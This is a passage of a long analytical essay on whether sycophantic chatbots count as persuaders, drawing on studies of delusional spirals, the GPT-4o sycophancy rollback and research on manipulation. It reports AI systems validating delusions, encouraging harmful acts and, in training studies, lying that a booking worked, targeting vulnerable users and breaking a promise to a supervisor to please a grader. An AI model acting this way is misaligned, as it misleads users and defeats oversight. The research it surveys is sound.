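Being 95% sure is a position, and the office worker didn't arrive with it. She was already leaning that way, but the chatbot supplied the degree of certainty. This weakens the argument that a sycophant isn't a persuader because it brings no position of its own. When she sent the opposite message about her manager, the sycophantic version of reply 3 reached the opposite conclusion with the same certainty. The sycophantic chatbot therefore pushes her away from doubt, whichever way she was leaning.

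This is probably the best argument for calling such a reply persuasion, though it doesn't show that anyone intended to strengthen the belief. A supporter of the reinforcement-based definition has to say that persuasion doesn't require intent, and can point to an awkward result of requiring it. Two people might read the same one-sided message, one from a chatbot with an assigned position and the other from a sycophantic chatbot, and both end up 95% confident and make a complaint. Under the goal-based definition, only the first person has encountered persuasion. It doesn't help much to reply that the two chatbots would respond differently to doubts, since neither reader expressed any.

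### The objection that this covers too much

The reinforcement-based definition is too broad. A crowd's cheers make a tired runner surer that she can finish, a maths teacher tells a pupil that his proof is right, and a therapist tells a client that it makes sense to be angry with a cruel parent. Each strengthens something the listener already thought, so each would count as persuasion. Even a railway timetable might count, since a passenger who thinks the train leaves at 6.10 becomes almost certain after looking it up. Limiting AI persuasion under this definition could also limit correct answers.

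The usual reply is that persuasion isn't wrong in itself. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* counts public campaigns against smoking and illegal drugs as persuasion, and few people would call those sinister. The disagreement is very old. Hogan recounts in *The SAGE Handbook of Persuasion* that Plato accused the sophists, who taught public speaking for a living, of teaching their students to flatter audiences. Aristotle treated persuasion as a power people could use for good or ill. If Aristotle was right, the teacher can accept the label without embarrassment, but separating warranted reinforcement from unwarranted requires a further test.

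One possible test is whether the support would have been missing if the belief had been false. The teacher would have marked a faulty proof wrong, and the timetable would have shown a different time, so the pupil and the passenger have good reason to be surer. A thorough sycophant would have backed the opposite belief on the same emails if the office worker had held it, so its agreement is no evidence about her manager. The goal-based view clears the sycophant of persuasion because it would have backed either belief, but on this test that same fact makes her added confidence unwarranted.

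The test also has to cover how much confidence a reply adds. An honest adviser might read the emails, conclude that her suspicion was slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and then say "there's no doubt about it". The adviser would be agreeing with her because of the evidence, but with a certainty that didn't depend on it.

Therapy passes the test as long as the therapist validates the client's anger without judging disputed facts after hearing only one side. Cheering is a harder case because the crowd would cheer even a runner who was about to collapse, so its support isn't a sign that she will finish. But she knows that crowds cheer everyone, and the encouragement may help her finish. An exception for beliefs that encouragement can help make true seems reasonable, though a developer could try to use it to defend a chatbot that praises every business plan.

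A critic can still ask what the word "persuasion" adds once this second test separates the cases, since people could simply object to unwarranted confidence. One answer is that the word affects what researchers measure. Velez and colleagues' hidden-persuasion chatbot argued against the view of every participant who had one, so their experiment could not record a chatbot strengthening an opinion. This is a reason to study reinforcement alongside conversion, but only a modest reason to call both persuasion.

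### Replies 1 to 5 under this definition

Reply 1 still isn't persuasion. Reply 2 is persuasion only if it leaves the office worker surer, so nobody can classify it just by reading it. Researchers could instead classify the reply by whether it raises confidence on average across many users, but that wouldn't show whether persuasion occurred in any one conversation.

Reply 3 fits the definition best if she believes it, because it expresses more certainty than she did or the emails support. It could also backfire if its certainty about a few cancelled meetings makes her wonder how carefully the chatbot read the emails.

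Tormala and Rucker report that people are more certain when the information they receive all points one way than when it is mixed. The office worker's emails contain mixed evidence, but the two facts that reply 4 gives her as reasons both point the same way. On their own, those facts might justify a small rise in confidence. Considered with the pay rise and the team-wide cancellations, they probably justify none.

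Reply 5 is the hardest case for the goal-based definition, but it is fairly easy under this view. It reinforces her suspicion and also shapes a new belief, because she had no belief about a file until the chatbot mentioned one. If she accepts both, both count as persuasion, whether or not anyone meant her to see a lawyer. A sensible suggestion that she hadn't thought of would count too, so how we should judge reply 5 depends on whether the emails support what it adds. They contain no sign of a file or a planned dismissal.

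## The view that user and chatbot amplify each other: the comparison with folie à deux

A third view is that in a long conversation, the user's messages shape the chatbot's replies and the replies shape the user's beliefs. Researchers call this loop bidirectional belief amplification. Both definitions of persuasion assume that a speaker influences a listener. On the third view, that assumption misdescribes these conversations, and it is a mistake to ask who persuaded whom because the user and the chatbot produced the belief together.

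Suppose the office worker keeps talking after reply 5. She writes, "A file? Personnel did ask me to update my job description last week." The chatbot answers that employers often do this before a dismissal. She then concludes that the pay rise must have been a cover. She supplied the original suspicion, the job description and the theory about the pay rise, while the chatbot supplied the idea of a file and the reason for thinking that the job description mattered. Neither had the whole story at the start, so it is odd to say that one talked the other into it.

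### Shared delusions in psychiatry

Supporters of this view compare the user and chatbot to people with folie à deux ("madness of two"), a delusion shared by two people in a close relationship. The French physicians Lasègue and Falret coined the term in 1877. *Folie a Deux* (Bhutani and Huremovic, 2021) lists Lasègue and Falret's three criteria: a more active and intelligent person imposes a delusion on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion has some plausibility. Psychiatrists call the first person the primary or inducer, and the second the secondary or recipient. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* reports that, in the original account, the secondary was mentally sound beforehand and the ideas fade quickly once the two are apart.

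Later writers distinguished four subtypes. In imposed psychosis, the 1877 version, the recipient accepts the delusion without resistance and drops it after separation. In communicated psychosis, the recipient resists at first but then adopts the delusion and keeps it long-term, even after separation. In simultaneous psychosis, both people develop the delusion at the same time, usually after some trigger, so there may be no inducer. In induced psychosis, the recipient already had other delusions and takes on new ones. Bhutani and Huremovic think these distinctions have little clinical significance today, but the distinctions are useful for asking which role a chatbot might play.

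Separation now looks like a less reliable cure than it did in 1877. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 published cases from 1993 to 2005. Doctors gave most secondaries medication and relied on separation alone for only eight. Twelve secondaries had a psychiatric diagnosis of their own, such as schizophrenia or depression, so the primary may have triggered an illness that would have developed anyway. Social isolation, the best-known risk factor, was present in 27 of the cases. These treatment choices don't show how well separation alone would have worked, and doctors probably publish their more unusual cases.

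It can also be hard to tell who the inducer is. Bhutani and Huremovic describe a 47-year-old woman who went into hospital with a stomach illness and, on the day she was due to leave, demanded an FBI escort. Her mother, who had been staying in the room with her, told the psychiatrists that the room was "tapped and wired". The two had lived alone together for 27 years, and during the interview control of the conversation shifted back and forth between them. By then, the psychiatrists couldn't determine which of them had started the delusion, though one of them may have.

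### The loop, step by step

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, *Nature Mental Health*, 2026) applies the comparison to chatbots in a framework with roughly four steps.

1. A user brings a belief or a worry, and tends to favour information that fits it and conclusions that feel comforting.
2. The chatbot validates the belief, because training on human ratings rewarded agreement, and adapts its manner to what the user has revealed.
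3. The user takes the fluent, confident reply as outside confirmation, especially if the chatbot has come to seem like a friend, and grows surer.
4. The stronger belief goes into the next message. It stays in the conversation history, and sometimes in a memory that lasts between conversations, and the chatbot's next reply depends on both.

The cycle then repeats. Meanwhile, the user may grow more attached to the chatbot and see less of the people who might have disagreed. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people who are isolated or who have conditions such as psychosis, in which people can form confident beliefs on little evidence. They expect subtler effects in everyone else, and say many aspects of the proposal are speculative. Step 3 is the most open to doubt, and researchers have used Bayesian models of spiralling to examine whether agreement alone could drive it.

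They tested the mechanism by simulating 300 ten-turn conversations, with one instance of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing the user and another playing the chatbot. The simulated users had varying degrees of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. In each conversation, the user began by complaining that their team hadn't invited them to lunch, a complaint much like the office worker's. A separate instance rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

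Dohnány and colleagues then used each side's paranoia rating to predict the other side's next one, controlling for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each side's own earlier paranoia. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, where zero would mean that one side's rating didn't help to predict the other's next. So paranoia spread in both directions, slightly more strongly from user to chatbot.

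The experiment had no human participants. The 0.374 describes how a language model plays a worried employee, and a real employee might be harder or easier to sway. The 0.450 is better evidence because it measures influence on an actual chatbot, but the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, also played both parts and graded them, so a quirk of that model could affect every number. The simulation shows that the feedback loop can occur, but not how often it does or whether it would occur with a person.

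### The loop in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in real chat logs. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots supplied 390,447 messages, and a language model marked each message that endorsed a delusion. The researchers estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of later ones along four routes. Strengths in the table are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before one message's influence falls by half.

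| Route | Momentary strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs much worse. This counts against the main rival account, in which chatbots only echo delusions that would have developed anyway, much as radio and television once supplied the content of delusions without causing them. The result isn't decisive, because the method only shows that one side's messages help to predict the other's. If a conversation turns to the delusion, both sides will probably endorse it more for a while, whoever is influencing whom. The labels also don't measure how firmly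 people believed what they wrote.

The last row shows, surprisingly, that a user's message has a strong effect on the chatbot that fades almost at once, whereas the chatbot's own endorsements go on making further endorsements likely. This complicates the argument that a sycophant has no target position because it would have backed the opposite view. The argument may hold for the first reply but much less so for the hundredth, when the chatbot has a long record of endorsing one side. However, Mehta and colleagues didn't model corrections, so their results can't show whether the chatbot would have dropped the belief if the user had.

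### A delusion spread across two parties

The philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) reaches a similar view in *Hallucinating with AI*, but starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can take place across a person and the tools they use. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries, which serves as his memory. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot, which one day includes a nonexistent museum in a list of Otto's favourites. If he relies on the chatbot as he relied on the notebook, the error is a failure of his own remembering and not only a false fact he received.

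The chatbot introduces the error in that example, but Osler is more interested in cases where the user introduces it and the chatbot sustains it. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his companion chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. It had also called his plan "very wise" and assured him that he was well trained. Doctors later judged that he was suffering from psychosis.

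Osler argues that a chatbot, unlike a notebook, works both as a tool and as a "quasi-Other", something users experience rather like a person even when they know it isn't one. People check their sense of reality against other people, and a chatbot seems to offer such a check while building on whatever the user has told it. The office worker is a partial exception because she pasted in emails. But she chose which emails to paste, and the chatbot has no other information about her manager, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation, though it can feel that way.

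Osler's account is the strongest version of the claim that user and chatbot produce the belief together, but the question of who contributed what remains. Otto's imaginary museum and Chail's mission differ in who supplied the error. Osler also suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that Sarai's support may have helped turn Chail's private delusion into action, which would mean the chatbot influenced him.

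### Who said it first

This amplification can be partly traced in chat logs. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times analysis reprinted by DT Next, reports that the exchange began with an innocuous question and that Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. Brooks asked for help naming the theory, and Futurism reports that they settled on "chronoarithmics", which ChatGPT praised for its "strong, clear identity". ChatGPT then offered to set out the theory's core principles.

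Brooks also had doubts. He asked for an honest opinion more than 50 times, and when he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". If persuading someone means overcoming their doubts, as the goal-based view suggests, ChatGPT's answers look more like persuasion than sycophancy. One could reply that Brooks was asking for reassurance, which a sycophant would give, and that he never said outright that the theory was wrong. Even so, it can't have been easy for him to tell sycophancy from persuasion.

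In the case of Eugene Torres, it is harder to separate the user's contribution from the chatbot's. Osler reports that Torres, who also had no history of mental illness, discussed with ChatGPT the theory that the world is a digital simulation, and came to believe that he was trapped in an illusion. In Osler's account, Torres and ChatGPT developed an increasingly elaborate account of reality between them. That supports the idea of a joint product, but Osler doesn't say which parts came from ChatGPT, so we can't tell from this case whether it mostly agreed or mostly led.

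*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of the same 19 people's logs, describes more of how events unfolded. The researchers used a language model to label messages with 28 codes, and its labels matched the majority view of human labellers on 77.9% of a test sample. The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. The paper also summarises what happened to each person, and the table compares what five of them brought to the conversation with what the chatbot added.

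| What the user brought | What the chatbot added |
|---|---|
| A belief in having invented faster-than-light travel | A comparison with Einstein |
| A discussion of physics | A mistaken explanation, from which the user concluded that they had found a way to see the future |
| A request for mind-blowing insights about reality | A new framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two went on to develop |
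| Articles and friends' accounts that counted against the chatbot's claims about AI sentience | A dismissal of that evidence, and a warning that the user was in danger for discovering something suppressed |
| A request for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality | The message, and later a claim that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding" with it |

Only the first case is close to pure agreement, and even there the chatbot's praise went further than the user did. In the second and third, the chatbot supplied the idea behind the delusion. The fourth is closest to ordinary persuasion, because the user brought contrary evidence and the chatbot argued against it. In the fifth, the user pasted the chatbot's message into new conversations and revised it, and the chatbot treated the results as a discovery, even though the user's evidence came from the chatbot's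 own words.

Some chatbots also gave instructions. One user, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. As with the lawyer in reply 5, the user hadn't asked for this plan, although the threat of violence came from him.

These people took part because a chatbot had harmed them, so their logs aren't representative of typical use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger sample. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They found that 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, whether or not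 they did so. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. This is probably an underestimate, because people who act on a false belief may never come back to say so.

Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the chatbot most often contributed by validating what the user already thought. False precision, meaning exact claims about things nobody could know, was the next most common, and outright fabrication was rare. The most common subject was what other people were thinking, which is also what the office worker asked about. In one group of conversations, users began with suspicions and the chatbot answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". The users took each confirmation as proof and went on to describe larger plots involving colleagues, relatives or government agencies. In most of the groups the researchers identified,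 the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

Here the users did much of the elaborating, while the chatbot agreed and expressed certainty, as in replies 2 and 3. Claude also gave instructions. When users handed over personal decisions, it most often wrote complete scripts for them, sometimes with commands such as "send this". Most of these users had asked what to do or say, unlike the office worker. Some sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Uninvited claims and plans like those in reply 5 may therefore be much rarer than plain validation in everyday use, and more common in the conversations that end worst.

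### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Folie à deux requires two people with a delusion, and a chatbot may have no beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" only as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs. This weakens the comparison more than the framework, because the loop needs the chatbot's replies to depend on the earlier conversation and the user to respond to them, and both could happen even if the chatbot believed nothing.

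The roles also don't match well. The user usually supplies the first idea and the chatbot accepts it without resistance, which makes the user the primary and the chatbot the secondary in an imposed psychosis. But psychiatrists following the 1877 account worried about the healthy secondary, and here the primary is at risk. The comparison works better if secondaries also elaborate on the delusions they take over, as Arnone and colleagues say in their summary of the original syndrome. A secondary who elaborates can give the primary something new to believe, so the roles have swapped if the office worker accepts the file in reply 5.

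Separation also works differently. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations loses the shared belief as soon as the user opens a new one, faster than any human secondary would recover, unless a saved memory or the user's pasting brings the old material back. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks broke free of the belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. The recipient in an imposed psychosis would be expected to recover after outside influence, so on this point Brooks resembles the secondary, even though he asked the first question. However, this is a single case, and getting a second opinion is not the same as being separated.

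The loop is a good description of how such beliefs grow, but whether the chatbot's influence on the user counts as persuasion still depends on the definition, however long the conversation runs. A loop consists of two influences, and researchers have had to estimate each separately to find it. Separating them is also useful in practice because a developer can change only the chatbot's half. For reply 5, separating them would mean checking whether the office worker had mentioned a file or a lawyer before the chatbot did.

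## Whether a goal can lie in the training or the company instead of the model

The chatbot's half of such a loop comes from its training, and a company decides what that training rewards. So even if the chatbot has no goal when it agrees with the office worker, there might be one in the training or at the company. This section uses the goal-based meaning of persuasion.

### Whose goal, and what it is about

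The goal could belong to the model, to the training process that shaped it, or to the company that ran the training. It could also be about what the user believes, or only about whether the user approves of the answer. The table shows what each combination would mean for the office worker.

| Owner | Goal about what she believes | Goal about whether she approves |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It picks words that will convince her that her manager wants her out | It picks words that will get a thumbs-up |
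| Training process | It scores answers by whether users reach a certain conclusion | It scores answers by whether users like them |
| Company | It wants users to reach a certain conclusion, as the recruitment firm does | It wants satisfied users who come back |

The goal-based definition covers only the middle column, and most of the evidence about sycophancy concerns the right-hand one. Finding that the company has a goal therefore isn't enough to show persuasion, because the goal may be about approval. But a goal about approval could still lead to persuasion if changing what users believe is a means of pleasing them. A car dealer who wants a commission, for example, also wants the customer to believe that the car is reliable.

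### Plutarch's flatterer

About 1,900 years ago, the Greek writer Plutarch wrote an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend. One of his methods is to pretend to change your mind. If you criticise an acquaintance, the flatterer will say he never liked the man, and if you later praise the same acquaintance, the flatterer will agree with that too. Plutarch compares the flatterer to a mirror. His method is much the same as testing whether a chatbot would have backed the opposite view.

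Plutarch's flatterer does have an aim. Like the courtier who agreed with the king, he only wants favour. Plutarch compares him to a perfume and a friend to a medicine, since both may smell pleasant but only the medicine is meant to heal. A friend wants what is good for the other person, so he is sometimes pleasant and sometimes not, whereas the flatterer will do anything to be agreeable. He tells a suspicious man, "Have you a suspicion? Then give it credence."

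However, some of the flatterers in the essay want their victims to believe particular things. They slander a man's real friends to drive them away. Medius, who led the flatterers around Alexander the Great, told them to slander freely, because even if the wound healed it would leave a scar. A flatterer who tells Alexander that a loyal general is a traitor has chosen a position and wants Alexander to accept it, even if only to stay in favour. That is persuasion, whereas joining in when Alexander praises himself is not. So flattery aimed at winning favour can still be persuasion, depending on whether the flatterer needs the other person to believe something new.

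### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

A chatbot can't be questioned about its motives as a courtier can, so researchers have looked for signs of a goal that don't depend on it having a mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it, and identifies four elements in earlier definitions of manipulation.

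A system has an incentive to do whatever would raise its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions, through the things they affect, to the reward. The system has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its actions to the reward.

This gives a precise way to separate a means from a side effect. Suppose the office worker gives reply 3 a thumbs-up because it agrees with her. The path from the reply to her rating runs through her pleasure at being agreed with, and any certainty she gains adds nothing to the reward. If she instead gives it a thumbs-up because it ended her doubts, the path runs through her certainty, so the training rewards making her certain. The same would be true if the company rewarded return visits and surer users came back more often. Carroll and colleagues point out that rewards over longer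 periods create more opportunities for manipulation.

The second element is intent, which matters because a system may have an incentive and never act on it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One possible test is to change the effect of the system's actions. If the system then adapts to maintain or increase its influence on a person, the influence looks planned. They also describe a stricter definition, based on criminal law, which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. They concede that there is no agreed way to measure intent.

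The other two elements are harm and covertness, meaning how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to change them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) adopts the behavioural reading of intent but warns against relying too heavily on covertness. Someone being guilt-tripped often knows what is happening, and it can still be manipulation.

### Replies 3 and 5 under this account

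There is an incentive to give reply 3 if confident agreement earns better ratings than a hedged answer. Two versions of the test for intent could show whether any goal was about approval or belief. In one, users distrust certainty and rate cautious answers higher. If the chatbot becomes cautious, it is adapting to keep their approval. In the other, users rate answers as before, but "there's no doubt about it" no longer convinces them. A chatbot with a goal about belief would look for more convincing words, while one with a goal about approval would have no reason to.

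The office worker can see that reply 3 agrees with her, but she can't see that she would have received an equally certain answer if she had written that she trusted her manager. Reply 3 is therefore partly covert. Whether it harms her depends on what she does next and whether she is right.

The incentive behind reply 5 is less clear. Users may like a dramatic warning because it shows that the chatbot is taking them seriously, but it isn't obvious that a thumbs-up depends on the user seeing a lawyer. She can see the advice, but she may not realise that the chatbot is guessing about the file. The advice may protect her if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, she may pay a legal bill and damage her relationship with her manager. Without seeing how the chatbot responds to changed circumstances, nobody could say that it intended either result.

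### Manipulation as indifference

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that someone can manipulate people by influencing them without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons. The manipulator still wants some effect on the other person, but doesn't have to hide anything or want the person to be wrong. Carroll and colleagues cite a related view from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who says that a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but doesn't have to be aware of intending to manipulate.

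This describes reply 3 better than an account based on intent does. If training favoured certainty because users liked it, the evidence in the emails did not affect how certain the chatbot sounded. Reply 5 is similar if the chatbot mentioned the file because it made a good story. Reply 2 is a weaker case because it doesn't present the question as settled, but a thorough sycophant would also have written it without regard to her reasons.

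However, Klenk's view is about manipulation, and reply 6 can persuade without manipulating. Likewise, reply 3 could be manipulative on this view without being persuasion, because nobody chose the conclusion. It is also unclear who is being indifferent. In the ordinary sense, someone is indifferent if they could have cared but didn't. It is strange to say this of a scoring formula and doubtful to say it of a model, so the most natural candidates are the people who choose the formula.

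### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented case shows how people at a company can make that choice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

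OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear from this account how much the ratings contributed.

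OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone at the company wanted users to reach particular conclusions about their managers or anything else. But the company did want users to like the model, and this led it to launch even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The small group of users who tried it had liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

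The episode is therefore good evidence that both a training process and a company can have a goal about approval, but it is no evidence that either had one about belief. Whether it shows indifference in Klenk's sense is debatable. OpenAI was trying to judge whether its answers were good but relied on a poor measure, which seems more like carelessness. That defence would be weaker for a company that did the same today. Such a company might foresee the effect without intending it, but if it knows that ratings can reward unwarranted agreement and doesn't check for it, it can hardly say that it cares whether its chatbot gives users good reasons.

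### When training for approval produced persuasion

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested how far training on user ratings could change a chatbot's behaviour. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the chatbot towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones. They tried four kinds of conversation, and the table shows which of them involved the user's state of mind.

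| The user's situation | What led to a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do | Did the rating depend on changing the user's mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the desire | Encourage it | No |
| Asks a political question that reveals a view | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | No |
| Is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it | Yes |
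| Wants to book a ticket, but the booking system fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip | Yes |

The researchers trained for approval in all four cases, but only the first two results are sycophancy, however extreme, because the users already held the desire or opinion and rated the chatbot right after its answer. In the other two, the chatbot could get a better rating by changing what the user believed or decided. It learned to ask a user who wanted to visit New York whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather, though no person had told it to argue against the trip.

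The ticket example is the best evidence that training for approval can produce something close to persuasion towards a particular conclusion. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead of learning to lie about bookings. It found another route to approval when one was blocked, which is the sign of intent in the behavioural test. But it did so through a different course of training, not in the middle of a conversation, so the result is better evidence about the training process than about any plan in the model.

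Williams and colleagues also tested a version of the first situation in which most users rated the chatbot badly for encouraging harm. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and to encourage only them. This looks like a deliberate search for easy targets, but it could also come from a simple learned association between descriptions of one kind of user and one kind of answer.

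Williams and colleagues tried to find out by having a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for the users' own good. Taken at face value, this would be evidence of intent. But the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and they thought the training had distorted this chatbot's reasoning.

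None of the users were real, and the researchers had set up some of them to reward bad behaviour. The researchers also called the third situation in the table unrealistic, and the model is several generations old. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce bad behaviour, but not how often today's chatbots behave that way.

### Whether the model itself seeks approval

More recent work has looked for a goal inside the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, to find out whether the model was reward-seeking, meaning that it acted on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

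They changed those beliefs to see whether behaviour followed. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and memos describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped these preferences. Setting the grader against someone else matters because a model that learns what the grader likes might assume that users and developers like it too. In one exercise, both copies had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

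| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later model's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users and company leaders in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against company leaders and involved no grader, its choices changed comparatively little over the run.

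This is fairly strong evidence that a goal about approval can belong to a model. However, Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and they had to assume that the invented documents changed nothing except the intended beliefs. The approval was also the grader's, not the user's. A model like this would presumably flatter or correct the office worker depending on which it thought the grader rewarded, and it could do either without having a goal about what she ended up believing.

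The same method might show whether it did. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on LessWrong, one of the researchers agreed that the method could be used to study sycophancy. An experimenter could teach one copy of a model to believe that graders reward answers that leave users more certain, and another copy to believe that graders reward answers that leave users less certain. If only the first copy wrote replies like reply 3, that would show that the model treated users' certainty as a goal, at least when it expected a reward.

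### From rewarding approval to persuading

People who think training makes a sycophant a persuader seem to have an argument like this in mind.

1. Training rewards answers that users approve of.
2. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them.
3. So training makes the chatbot agree more often.
4. Agreement makes users surer of what they already believe.
5. So the chatbot persuades its users.

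Step 3 is plausible, although the tendency in step 2 is modest and varies with who does the rating. Step 4 is an empirical claim. But even if steps 1 to 4 are true, step 5 doesn't follow under the goal-based definition.

One objection is that selection for a trait isn't intention. Birds eat the moths that stand out against tree bark, so the surviving moths match the bark, but no moth is trying to hide. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. They add that a model can earn high reward without having any idea of reward. A chatbot that earned approval by agreeing may likewise have learned only to agree. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, so knowing what training rewarded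 doesn't settle what a model is pursuing.

A regulator might reply that none of this matters, because the public needs to know which way the training pushes a chatbot, and finding that out doesn't require settling whether the chatbot has intentions. Some laws already don't require intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulating a financial market must be intentional to break the rules in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. Franklin and colleagues recommended their behavioural reading of intent to European lawmakers because it makes no assumptions about how a system works inside. A regulator could also ask a company for its reward signals, or measure how sure people are after talking to each of two versions of a chatbot, one trained with more weight on user ratings.

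That comparison would have to use the right conversations. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, even after learning to encourage drug use.

The regulator seems right that a goal can lie outside the model. If a company keeps rewarding a result that it has measured, it makes little difference to users whether the model wants that result. But this doesn't show that the goal is to change what users believe. Training that rewards approval promotes a belief only when the approval depends on that belief, as it did when the ticket couldn't be booked. A regulator could drop this requirement too and count every effect on people's beliefs, but that would include a great deal, such as a program described by Carroll and colleagues that chooses maths exercises to help students learn. The program has an incentive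 to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs.

The answer for reply 3 depends largely on why people give it a thumbs-up. If they would have liked "I think you're right" just as much, the added certainty won no extra approval, so approval can't explain why the chatbot expressed it. If they prefer certainty because it settles their doubts, the training has been pushing users towards settled beliefs, though not towards any particular belief. A defender of the goal-based definition would then have to say whether being certain, no matter about what, can count as a position that somebody chose.

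## Whether agreement alone can change a belief: two Bayesian models and a test

The argument that a sycophant persuades its users assumes that agreement makes people surer of what they already believe. This assumption may be wrong, because a thorough sycophant's agreement is no evidence about the office worker's manager. If she knows she is talking to one, she should stay as unsure as she was. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used probability theory to work out when a sensible user would become surer anyway. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, did the same with a different model and then ran an experiment.

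### What a confirming message is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 50% has odds of 1, and a belief of 75% has odds of 3. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

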